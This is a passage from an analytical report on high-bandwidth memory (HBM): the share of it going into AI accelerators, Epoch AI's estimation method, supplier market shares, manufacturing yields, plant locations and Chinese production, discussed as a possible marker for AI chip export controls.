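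The gap will probably grow in 2027. The two forecasts for that year range from 2.5 million to 5.1 million LPUs, equivalent to 1.6 to 3.2 million H100s. That would be 7 to 14 percent of the total if GPU sales stayed at their current level, and less if they continued to grow. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has said he would give LPUs about a quarter of the space in a data center for programming applications, according to 财联社. Amazon plans to install LPUs alongside more than a million Nvidia GPUs.

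Cerebras has so far added little to the supply of AI computing power. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $211 million, about 0.2 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Its contract with OpenAI is much larger. At 30,000 wafers, the contract would provide the computing speed of about 470,000 H100s, but Cerebras will deliver the wafers over several years.

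GDDR cards are the largest uncertainty, because Nvidia doesn't report how many RTX PRO cards it sells for AI servers. Nvidia's advertised speed for the RTX PRO 6000 implies a TPP of about 8,000, so each million cards would add the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, or about 2.5 percent of the year's total. Gaming cards that customers use for AI would add more.

### Whether designers would switch

High HBM prices have so far led Nvidia to use less HBM per chip, but not to stop using it. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reported that a worsening shortage had reached even the company's most advanced products. The Rubin Ultra versions under test had as little as 192 GB of memory, compared with a terabyte in earlier plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. A month later, Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts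 Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, described a move from stacks of twelve DRAM dies to stacks of eight.

Shorter stacks hold a third less data if the dies are the same, but they have the same interface and can supply the same bandwidth. A chip with eight short stacks would look almost the same to an inspector as one with eight tall stacks. Estimates of the number of accelerators based on gigabytes of HBM would need to be adjusted for stack height, but estimates based on the number of stacks would not.

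The shortage also affects the alternatives to some degree. GDDR and LPDDR are also DRAM, and the same three companies that lead in HBM make most of both. Even Cerebras needs DRAM outside the wafer, because each of its systems comes with a server that stores key-value caches in 6 TB of DDR5. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the parts cost per rack from $350,000 to $450,000 after memory prices rose. SRAM isn't subject to DRAM prices, but it costs even more per bit. Customers are buying LPUs and Cerebras systems for their speed, and the return of the CPX with HBM4 suggests that Nvidia considers HBM worth its price even for prefill.

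A rule that restricted only chips with HBM would create a much stronger incentive to switch to chips without it. The original CPX shows that a leading designer could plan a GDDR chip with several times the H100's computing speed. Such chips would be slow at generating text, but a developer who mainly wanted to train models might accept that to avoid the rule. China's DDR4 supercomputers are a precedent for building large machines around slower memory when HBM is hard to get. Designing and manufacturing a new processor usually takes several years, but Nvidia's RTX PRO cards and Cerebras's wafers are available now.

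The rule would be harder to evade if it also covered every chip above a certain computing speed. At the US threshold of 4,800 TPP, it would cover the LPU, the RTX PRO 6000, the original CPX and the WSE-3, which has a TPP of about 250,000. It would also include the RTX 5090, so regulators would need an exemption for gaming cards and a way to keep AI developers from buying them in bulk.

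## The share of HBM output that goes into AI accelerators

Chips other than AI accelerators make up a much smaller share of HBM sales than of the products that use HBM. The chips described so far include more than fifteen that carry HBM but are not AI accelerators. Yet at $12 per gigabyte, a typical price in 2025, the 635,904 stacks in the Fugaku supercomputer would cost $61 million, or about 0.2 percent of world spending on HBM that year.

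For an inspector who finds a chip with HBM, the share of HBM output that goes into AI accelerators is more useful than the number of kinds of chip that use HBM, because the share determines how likely the chip is to be an accelerator. The number of kinds matters when writing a legal definition, since each kind may need an exemption.

### How Epoch AI estimates the share

Memory makers don't publish a full list of who buys their HBM. The research group Epoch AI therefore works backward from sales of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025:

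1. Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip the designer sold, mostly from revenue, average prices and the mix of products.
2. It moves the memory back to the time when the chip received it. That happens about eight weeks before the sale, so two-thirds of a quarter's HBM goes to the previous quarter and one-third stays in the same one.
3. It adds memory in chips that the designer had made but not sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia could no longer ship to China after April 2025. It also adds HBM that Nvidia and AMD had bought but not yet used.
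4. It multiplies the number of chips by the HBM per chip and the price per gigabyte. It then divides by the packaging yield, because a failed package takes its stacks with it.
5. It divides the result by the value of the world's HBM supply in that quarter.

Suppose Nvidia sold a million B300s, its Blackwell chip with 288 GB of HBM, in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $12 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 95 percent, their memory would cost

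1,000,000 × 288 GB × $12 ÷ 0.95 = $3.6 billion.

Two-thirds of this, $2.4 billion, falls in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates the world market in that quarter at $9.5 billion, so these chips would account for about 25% of it.

The annual totals are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM for the four designers | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| World HBM market | $18 billion | $35 billion |
| The four designers' share | 67% | 90% |
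| Nvidia's share | 46% | 69% |
| Remainder | $5.9 billion | $3.5 billion |

The four designers' share of HBM output stayed between 64 and 68 percent throughout 2024, then rose to about 85 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 92 percent in the third and 97 percent in the fourth. Nvidia accounts for most of the increase. Its HBM consumption nearly tripled in a year, largely because the B300 has more than three times the memory of an H100. A fall in Chinese purchases also left more HBM for American designers.

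The market research firm TrendForce arrived at similar figures for 2025. Epoch AI reports them as 68 percent for Nvidia, 10 percent for AMD, 9 percent for Google and 8 percent for Amazon. These add up to 95 percent, which would leave 5 percent for everyone else, half the remainder in the figures above.

### What the remainder contains

Epoch AI gets the remainder by subtraction, so it includes every use of HBM that the estimates for the four designers don't cover. Much of that HBM is also used for AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and Cambricon among the AI chip designers it doesn't track. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (October 2025) described Meta and Huawei as emerging large buyers.

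Chinese AI companies were especially important in the fourth quarter of 2024. The remainder that quarter was about $2.65 billion, and Epoch AI calculates that Samsung's exports to China in December alone may have made up half to two-thirds of it ($1.3 billion to $1.7 billion), as Chinese companies stocked up before the US export control.

Some of the remainder is HBM that had not yet gone into a chip. Google and Amazon rely on outside partners to have their chips made, and Epoch AI has no figures for those partners' inventories. Any HBM the partners hold therefore counts as part of the remainder, even if it later goes into a Google accelerator. Only the rest went to supercomputer CPUs, FPGAs, router chips and other products outside AI.

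The remainder is thus closer to an upper limit on non-AI use than an estimate of it. Non-AI use could still be higher, because Epoch AI may have overestimated how much HBM the four designers used, and because some of the Nvidia and AMD GPUs in the total go to scientific supercomputers, whose owners may use them mainly for simulation.

### Uncertainty in the estimate

The supply figures are based on statements by Micron, which has a commercial interest in how large the market looks. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the 2024 market at $16 billion. By June 2025, the company's figure was $18 billion, according to an *Earnings call transcript*. Using the lower figure would raise the four designers' share in 2024 from 67 to 76 percent.

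Micron's figure for 2025 changed even more, rising from "over $25 billion" in September 2024 to over $30 billion in December and over $35 billion in March 2025, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. It has since stayed at about $35 billion. Epoch AI cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $36 billion, which would lower the four designers' share to 88 percent.

The quarterly figures are less reliable because they depend on an estimate of the total HBM market, which Epoch AI gets by dividing one memory maker's HBM revenue by its estimated market share. If a maker has $2 billion in HBM revenue, a 20 percent share implies a total of $10 billion, while an 18 percent share implies about $11 billion. The 97 percent figure for the last quarter of 2025 also depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigns to that quarter.

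The choice of period affects the supply figure because the market was growing so fast. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI compared chips sold in 2025 with the HBM supply from about November 2024 to November 2025, to allow for the eight weeks between packaging and sale. This reduced the supply figure from $35 billion to $31.6 billion. The four designers' share was still above 90 percent, because the estimate of their consumption also covered a different period.

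An error in the assumed price of HBM affects only the numerator of this share, because Epoch AI calculates the designers' spending from gigabytes and that price but takes the world total from reported revenue. If the assumed price were 10 percent too high, the true share in 2025 would be about 82 percent.

Inventory adds a smaller error. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes roughly three-quarters of that to data-center GPUs and assumes that HBM makes up between 30 and 70 percent of this portion. Going from 30 to 70 percent changes the 2025 share by about three percentage points.

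Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations, each with different values for these uncertain inputs. In about 5 percent of them, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, which is impossible. If errors in the other direction are equally likely, there is also about a 5 percent chance that their true share was below 80 percent.

### From dollars to packages

Inspectors see stacks and packages, and AI's share of those is smaller than its share of HBM spending. S&P Global (2025) reports that analysts put the average price of Micron's HBM at $1.49 per unit. The unit must be a gigabit, since a whole stack costs far more, so the price is about $12 per gigabyte. Epoch AI uses $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2E, so older HBM is no cheaper per gigabyte, but older stacks cost less because they hold less. At $12 per gigabyte, an 8 GB stack costs $96 and a 36 GB stack of HBM3E costs $432.

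Non-AI chips often use fewer and smaller stacks than AI accelerators do. Fujitsu's A64FX and the largest Juniper Express 5 each have four 8 GB stacks, or 32 GB per package. A Blackwell GPU with 192 GB has eight 24 GB stacks. For the same money, a buyer could buy three times as many 8 GB stacks as 24 GB stacks, enough to equip six A64FX packages for every Blackwell GPU.

These two types of package can stand in for all HBM chips in a rough calculation of the chance that a randomly chosen one is an AI accelerator. The low assumption is that non-AI chips take 1 percent of HBM spending. The high assumption is that they take the entire remainder, 10 percent. If the price per gigabyte is the same for everyone, the chances are

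low non-AI use: 99 ÷ (99 + 1 × 6) = 94 percent

high non-AI use: 90 ÷ (90 + 10 × 6) = 60 percent.

For stacks, the multiplier is 3 instead of 6.

| AI accelerators' share of | Low non-AI use | High non-AI use |
|---|---|---|
| HBM spending | 99% | 90% |
| HBM stacks | 97% | 75% |
| Packages with HBM | 94% | 60% |

The result is sensitive to the amount of memory in each package. B300s have 288 GB, which would lower both chances. Many custom AI chips had only 96 GB in 2025, which would raise them.

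The high assumption is hard to believe, though. At $12 per gigabyte, $3.5 billion a year buys about 290 million GB, enough for 9 million packages of 32 GB. That is 57 times the number of processors in Fugaku. Even under the low assumption, there would be enough for more than five Fugakus a year.

Packaging provides another check. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used 98 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024. All other customers, including makers of router chips and FPGAs, shared the remaining 2 percent. If their chips had interposers half the size of an accelerator's, they would have made up about 4 percent of the packages, and at least 96 percent would have been AI accelerators.

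This check has gaps because packaging was unusually scarce at the time and Intel packages its own HBM chips elsewhere. From the second quarter of 2025, the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to between 83 and 86 percent, but TSMC was adding capacity quickly and some of its capacity was probably idle. On balance, the evidence favors the low assumption, and probably at least 90 percent of packages with HBM from 2025 were AI accelerators.

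### Comparison with logic wafers

Processor dies would be a much worse marker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge (3- to 5-nanometer) logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. These processes also make chips for phones, PCs and network equipment. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than the four designers' accelerators combined.

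The gap is wider for individual dies. A large accelerator die covers about 800 square millimeters and a phone processor roughly 100, so a wafer yields about eight times as many phone processors, even before counting defects. If all the other wafers went to chips of that size, accelerators would use 11 percent of the wafers but make up less than 2 percent of the advanced dies.

But AI's share of these wafers is rising quickly. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank IFP, cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI would take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Those figures cover one process at one company, so they aren't directly comparable with the 11 percent, but they suggest that an advanced wafer will become better evidence of AI production. Phone dies will still outnumber accelerators because they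 are so much smaller. At 86 percent of the wafers and the same die sizes, accelerators would make up about 43 percent of the dies.

### How price drives out other users

HBM is now the largest component cost of an AI chip by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) covers the same four designers and counts memory, processor dies, packaging and smaller parts such as the substrate and power supply, but not servers or networks.

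| Component | Share of spending, first quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

HBM's share of component spending probably rose, but by how much is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied only the cost of memory, the share ranged from 48 to 56 percent at the start and from 60 to 67 percent at the end. When it also set all other costs to the opposite extreme, the ranges widened to 42 to 62 percent and 54 to 73 percent, which overlap. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

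AI companies can bear this cost because their chips sell for many times what the parts cost. Epoch AI puts the components of an H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, at $3,480, and IFP reports that Nvidia offered the chip to Chinese buyers for about $27,000. The H200 has 141 GB of HBM, which costs about $1,700 at $12 per gigabyte. If the price of HBM doubled, Nvidia would pay about $1,700 more per chip, or about 6 percent of the $27,000 selling price.

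A gaming card is far more exposed to HBM prices. If AMD sold a card with 16 GB of HBM at the Fury X's price of $649, the memory would cost $192. Doubling the HBM price would add almost 30 percent of the card's selling price. Makers of routers and FPGAs are somewhere in between, since their products are expensive but sell in much smaller numbers.

HBM is expensive partly because it uses so much silicon. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) expects HBM to take 22 percent of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but to supply only 9 percent of the bits. Each gigabit of HBM therefore needs almost three times as much wafer as a gigabit of other DRAM:

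(22 ÷ 9) ÷ (78 ÷ 91) = 2.9.

A memory maker that could sell either HBM or DDR5 would want roughly three times as much per gigabit for HBM, before counting the extra cost of stacking. For a while, HBM sold for even more than that. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports TrendForce's finding that HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. TrendForce expected HBM3E to cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026, because DDR5 prices were rising sharply.

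High DDR5 prices weaken the price argument for HBM as a marker, at least temporarily, because a designer saves less by avoiding HBM. But by the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, memory makers were earning more per wafer from server DDR5 than from HBM, so they had little reason to sell HBM cheaply to new customers. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise to several times their current level in 2027.

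Short supply may now exclude small buyers more than high prices do. Micron said in December 2025 that it had agreed on prices and volumes for its entire 2026 supply of HBM. A network company that needed a few thousand stacks in spring 2026 would have had to find another supplier, but IFP reports that Samsung and SK hynix had also sold out for the year.

### Evidence for 2026 and beyond

Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the evidence for 2026 is indirect. Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow about 40 percent a year, which implies roughly $49 billion in 2026. In October 2025, TrendForce expected HBM consumption to grow by more than 70 percent in 2026, which it attributed to new Nvidia GPUs and accelerators from Google and Amazon. If non-AI users spent the same amount as in 2025 while the market grew by 40 percent, their share would fall from 1 percent to 0.7 percent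 under the low assumption, or from 10 percent to 7 percent under the high one.

The share that Epoch AI measures could still fall, because it covers only four designers. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that the HBM needed for custom AI chips, measured in bits, will grow 35-fold from 2024 to 2028. Google accounts for most of it, but Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia, which Epoch AI doesn't count, also contribute. If demand from these two grows faster than the rest, the uncounted share will grow even though more of the world's HBM is going to AI.

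Supply will probably stay short for at least another year. In August 2026, TrendForce projected that shipments measured in bits would grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 but still fall behind demand. That month, *2028년 HBM 벌써 동났다?* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) reported figures from the Korean brokerage Meritz Securities on how much large customers were already requesting for 2028. Broadcom wanted 35 to 40 billion gigabits, Nvidia 30 billion, Google 20 billion and AMD 10 billion. These requests totaled 1.7 to 1.8 times the 55 billion gigabits that market researchers had forecast for the whole world.

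Requests overstate eventual purchases, since buyers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. These requests may also count some memory twice, because Broadcom helps build Google's accelerators. The three requests other than Google's still total 75 to 80 billion gigabits, at least 36 percent more than the forecast for all buyers.

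## The companies that make HBM

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In February 2026, AI Frontiers put their combined share of HBM wafer production at 97 percent. The most likely fourth supplier is CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM maker, which started making a recent generation of HBM in small quantities this year.

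### Market shares

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each company's share of HBM revenue:

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

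(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein based the estimate on South Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company produces or packages its HBM (Kwon Seo-ah, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

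Bernstein and Counterpoint disagree about the second quarter, though. Bernstein puts third-quarter growth at 33 percent for Samsung and 11 percent for SK hynix, which implies second-quarter revenues of $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Counterpoint put SK hynix's second-quarter share at one and a half times Samsung's. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares still leaves SK hynix about 26 percent ahead in the third quarter. Samsung is catching up on either set of figures, but it is not clear that it leads.

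All these figures are shares of revenue. Kwon Seo-ah also reports forecasts for 2027 by the bank UBS, which give Samsung 41 percent and SK hynix 39 percent of bits. The 97 percent from AI Frontiers is a share of wafers. The three measures can differ a lot for the same company. A company that sells the newest and most expensive generation has a higher share of revenue than of bits, and one that throws away most of its dies has a higher share of wafers than of bits.

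Shares of the whole DRAM market are also easy to mistake for HBM shares. In Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, reported in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), Samsung had 38 percent of the whole DRAM market, SK hynix 29, Micron 21 and CXMT 9. Almost all of CXMT's 9 percent is ordinary memory.

### What moved the shares

Samsung began mass production of HBM2 in 2016, two years before SK hynix, but dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small, according to Ray Wang's December 2024 analysis, *Export Controls and HBM*. When AI demand arrived, Samsung struggled to get the most advanced HBM through Nvidia's qualification, the testing a buyer does on a supplier's stacks before ordering in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for 69 percent of HBM spending in 2025, so a supplier that fails its tests loses access to most of the market. Samsung also earned about 20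 percent of its 2024 HBM revenue in China, and the US export control of December 2024 reduced those sales.

Samsung took more risk with HBM4. DRAM makers label their successive manufacturing processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each with smaller memory cells than the one before. Samsung went straight to 1c for its HBM4, while competitors kept the 1b process they had used for HBM3E (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Samsung also makes the base die itself, with a 4-nanometer logic process. A new process usually starts with lower yields, but it gave Samsung a fast product. Samsung began commercial shipments to its largest customer in February 2026.

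Meanwhile, a problem with the data signals in SK hynix's HBM4 delayed customer qualification, according to a June TrendForce finding cited by Kwon Seo-ah. The delay pushed full production into the third quarter, and SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary server and low-power memory. Kwon Dong-jun (2026), in *젠슨 황 “메모리 3사 HBM4 퀄 통과…양산 진행 중”*, reported that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Korean reporters on June 5 that all three suppliers had qualified and were in mass production. But Sherri Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*, reported that SK hynix began volume shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia only at the end of that month.

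Some of Samsung's 12-point gain in the second quarter probably came from its older products, or from SK hynix moving capacity to other memory, rather than from HBM4. Most HBM revenue in that quarter still came from HBM3E, according to Counterpoint Research, which expected HBM4 shipments to become visible only in the second half of the year. HBM4 should matter more from the third quarter on. Samsung forecast in July that its HBM4 revenue would more than triple in that quarter, and Counterpoint expects the company to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027.

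### Why so few companies make HBM

A company has to be good at making DRAM before it can make HBM, and few companies are. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earned 87 percent of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Qimonda, once Europe's leading DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2009, and CXMT is the only newcomer since then to reach a comparable scale.

CXMT's history gives an idea of the cost of entry. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces the company's technology to a license for Qimonda's patents and to engineers from Qimonda, American companies, South Korea and Taiwan. Hefei's state investors paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, nine years after its founding, and by then had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan (about $5 billion). A private investor would probably have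 given up before then. Nearly all of that money went into ordinary DRAM rather than HBM.

HBM also requires a second set of skills. To form the through-silicon vias, a plant etches deep holes into the wafer, fills them with metal, glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds the back of the wafer until the metal shows. An ordinary DRAM line lacks the tools for this. Patel and colleagues call these tools the main bottleneck in converting DRAM capacity to HBM, which is why the industry measures HBM capacity by how many wafers a company can put through this process.

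The vias also have to carry enough power to the top of the stack. DRAM loses its data unless the chip rewrites every cell many times a second, which draws a lot of current. In HBM3E, SK hynix spread power vias all around the die instead of placing them in two banks, and used almost six times as many. This cut the voltage lost on the way up by as much as 75 percent. Micron never sold standard HBM3, but it caught up in the HBM3E generation by concentrating on the same problem. Design skill can therefore let a company skip a generation, though Micron already had decades of experience with DRAM.

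Stacking the dies is the next obstacle. Samsung and Micron heat and press the dies together one at a time, with a film between them. SK hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with a molding compound. This method is faster and removes heat better. According to *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025), SK hynix spent years developing the compound with the Japanese company Namics and has exclusive rights to it.

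Even the established makers depend on a few toolmakers. Hanmi, a Korean company, had a near monopoly on the machines that bond HBM dies. After SK hynix ordered machines from a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants in April 2025. Patel and colleagues judged that SK hynix could have kept shipping its main products for only weeks or months without the engineers. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back.

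Losses from making the dies and from stacking them compound. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's HBM3 with 35 percent of DRAM dies passing their tests and 70 percent of 8-layer stacks surviving assembly, so about 25 percent of the dies end up in a working stack. If all eight bonds are equally reliable, each succeeds about 95.6 percent of the time. At that rate, only 59 percent of 12-layer stacks, which need twelve bonds, would survive.

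The table shows the results of building 1,000 DRAM dies into 12-layer stacks. For the experienced maker, it assumes that 90 percent of dies pass and 98 percent of bonds succeed.

| | Experienced maker | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM dies made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dies that pass their tests | 900 | 350 |
| 12-layer stacks assembled | 75 | 29 |
| Stacks that work | 59 | 17 |
| Share of dies in working stacks | 71% | 20% |

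The gap of only 2.4 percentage points per bond, together with the worse dies, leaves CXMT with less than a third as many stacks from the same silicon. Both results are close to the HBM3E figures industry sources gave Reuters in October, around 70 percent for SK hynix and 20 to 30 percent for CXMT.

Testing the dies before stacking is essential. If CXMT stacked untested dies, about one 8-layer stack in 4,400 would contain eight good ones.

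Customer qualification is the last step, and a supplier can fail it after succeeding at all the earlier ones. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centers, so a buyer has good reason to reject a supplier whose stacks are slightly worse. This barrier is lower in China because CXMT's customers can't freely buy from anyone else.

### Where the plants are

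Freed and colleagues describe HBM production as concentrated in a few facilities in East Asia. Micron is an American company, but it has made its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

| Company | DRAM dies | Stack assembly | New sites the company has announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea | Icheon and Cheongju | Yongin, South Korea (DRAM); Cheongju (packaging); West Lafayette, Indiana (packaging) |
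| Samsung | Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, South Korea | Cheonan and Asan, South Korea | Pyeongtaek (DRAM); Cheonan (packaging) |
| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung, Taiwan | Taichung | Singapore (packaging); Boise, Idaho (DRAM); Hiroshima (DRAM) |

An agreement that tracked HBM would have to cover these eight cities, the Chinese sites described below, and the new plants as they open. Micron broke ground on its HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025. SK hynix announced its $3.87 billion Indiana plant in 2024 and planned to start production there in 2028. That plant will stack dies that SK hynix makes in South Korea, so tracking its HBM would still require access to Korean DRAM plants.

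Base dies can come from another location. SK hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC in Taiwan, while Samsung makes its own. Micron used a DRAM process for its HBM4 base die, although the industry has generally moved to logic processes. Zakaria reports that Micron has turned to TSMC for HBM4E.

Most of the plants that make DRAM for HBM also make ordinary memory, sometimes in the same building. The equipment that makes through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through the stacked chips, is a better sign of HBM production than the plant itself, but a company can install more of it without any construction visible from outside.

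### Chinese production

CXMT has moved quickly through the generations of HBM but has produced little of each. Ray Wang wrote in December 2024 that it had only recently begun mass production of HBM2. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners, with large-scale production due in 2026. But by June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to stabilize its 8-layer HBM3 and might skip to HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

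The most detailed account, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), reported in late October that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One of Reuters' sources said the samples performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. This may be because CXMT makes most of its DRAM on the 1z process, which Zakaria had judged good enough only up to HBM3. CXMT's product is therefore about two years behind SK hynix's if it is counted as HBM3E, but about four years behind in performance. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

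Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has its own line of HBM. In September 2025 it announced two types, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, for its Ascend 950 series of accelerators. By Huawei's figures, HiZQ 2.0 gives an accelerator 144 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, both more than an H100 has. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to make up for slower memory with custom designs that don't follow JEDEC's standards.

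It is unclear who makes Huawei's HBM. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that XMC, a company in Wuhan, produced the wafers and SJSemi packaged them, both at the scale of a research project. AI Frontiers thought CXMT might make most of Huawei's HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, November 2026) reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, and that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. If both claims are true, Huawei is either shipping very little HBM or using DRAM dies from abroad.

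JHICC, a DRAM maker in Fujian province, is the third Chinese producer. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that JHICC was making small amounts of HBM2E with mature processes, mainly for testing and niche uses.

| Maker | Generation | Status in late 2026 | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | HBM3E, with performance closer to HBM3 | Samples delivered, limited production planned by year-end | Hefei, Beijing, Shanghai |
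| Huawei | HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 | Shipping, source undisclosed | Possibly Wuhan (wafers) |
| JHICC | HBM2E | Small scale as of January | Fujian |

CXMT has DRAM plants in Hefei and Beijing, and a third is under way in Shanghai. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* reports that the company was aiming to produce HBM in Shanghai by the end of the year. CXMT works with outside packaging companies such as Tongfu Microelectronics, so its HBM stacks may be assembled outside its own plants.

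### Dies, stacks and wafers in the forecasts

Published forecasts of Chinese HBM output use different units, and mixing them up can change the result severalfold. In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese companies could produce about 7 million HBM dies that year, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. It assumed eight stacks per chip and that 70 percent of the packaged chips would work:

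7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500.

This treats every die as a whole stack. If the 7 million are individual DRAM dies and each stack has eight of them, there are only 875,000 stacks:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 76,600.

With 12-layer stacks, the result would be about 51,000. The estimate of 600,000 chips is therefore eight to twelve times too high if "dies" refers to individual dies rather than whole stacks.

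AI Frontiers may have meant stacks, since it uses "HBM chips" for stacks elsewhere in the article. In that case its arithmetic is right, but its forecast is far above SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2 million CXMT stacks in 2026, reported in The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*. SemiAnalysis converted these into 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. At eight stacks each, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 accelerators if no packages fail. If 70 percent of packages work, as AI Frontiers assumes, the number falls to 175,000. The 600,000 figure is at least twice what SemiAnalysis's forecast supports, whichever unit AI Frontiers meant.

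Wafer forecasts need even more conversion. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and they expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. At the density of SK hynix's HBM3, a 16-gigabit die covers 100 square millimeters, so a wafer holds roughly 600. With a yield of 25 percent and 8-layer stacks, 30,000 wafers a month would give

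30,000 × 600 × 0.25 ÷ 8 = 562,500 stacks a month.

That is 6.75 million stacks a year, or 108 million GB, which is less than 4 percent of the HBM sold worldwide in 2025, based on sales of $35 billion at $12 per gigabyte. It would still supply more than 800,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, before packaging losses. CXMT's actual output this year has surely been much lower, since wafers take months to process and Reuters' sources described only limited production.

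SemiAnalysis has revised its view of CXMT. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's capacity for through-silicon vias to match Micron's by the end of that year. Wang and colleagues later put CXMT at 5,000 wafers a month for the same date, about 1 percent of the world total. CXMT may have installed the tools and left most of them idle, but either way the expected capacity did not turn into HBM.

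### How long the concentration will last

The best argument for fast Chinese progress is that CXMT is no longer small. Wang and colleagues expect it to reach 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with 385,000 for Micron. Its operating margin in the first quarter was about 70 percent, so it can pay for failed experiments. It also has customers waiting. Reuters reports that smuggled or re-exported HBM can cost Chinese chipmakers several times the normal price, and that Huawei and three competitors raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

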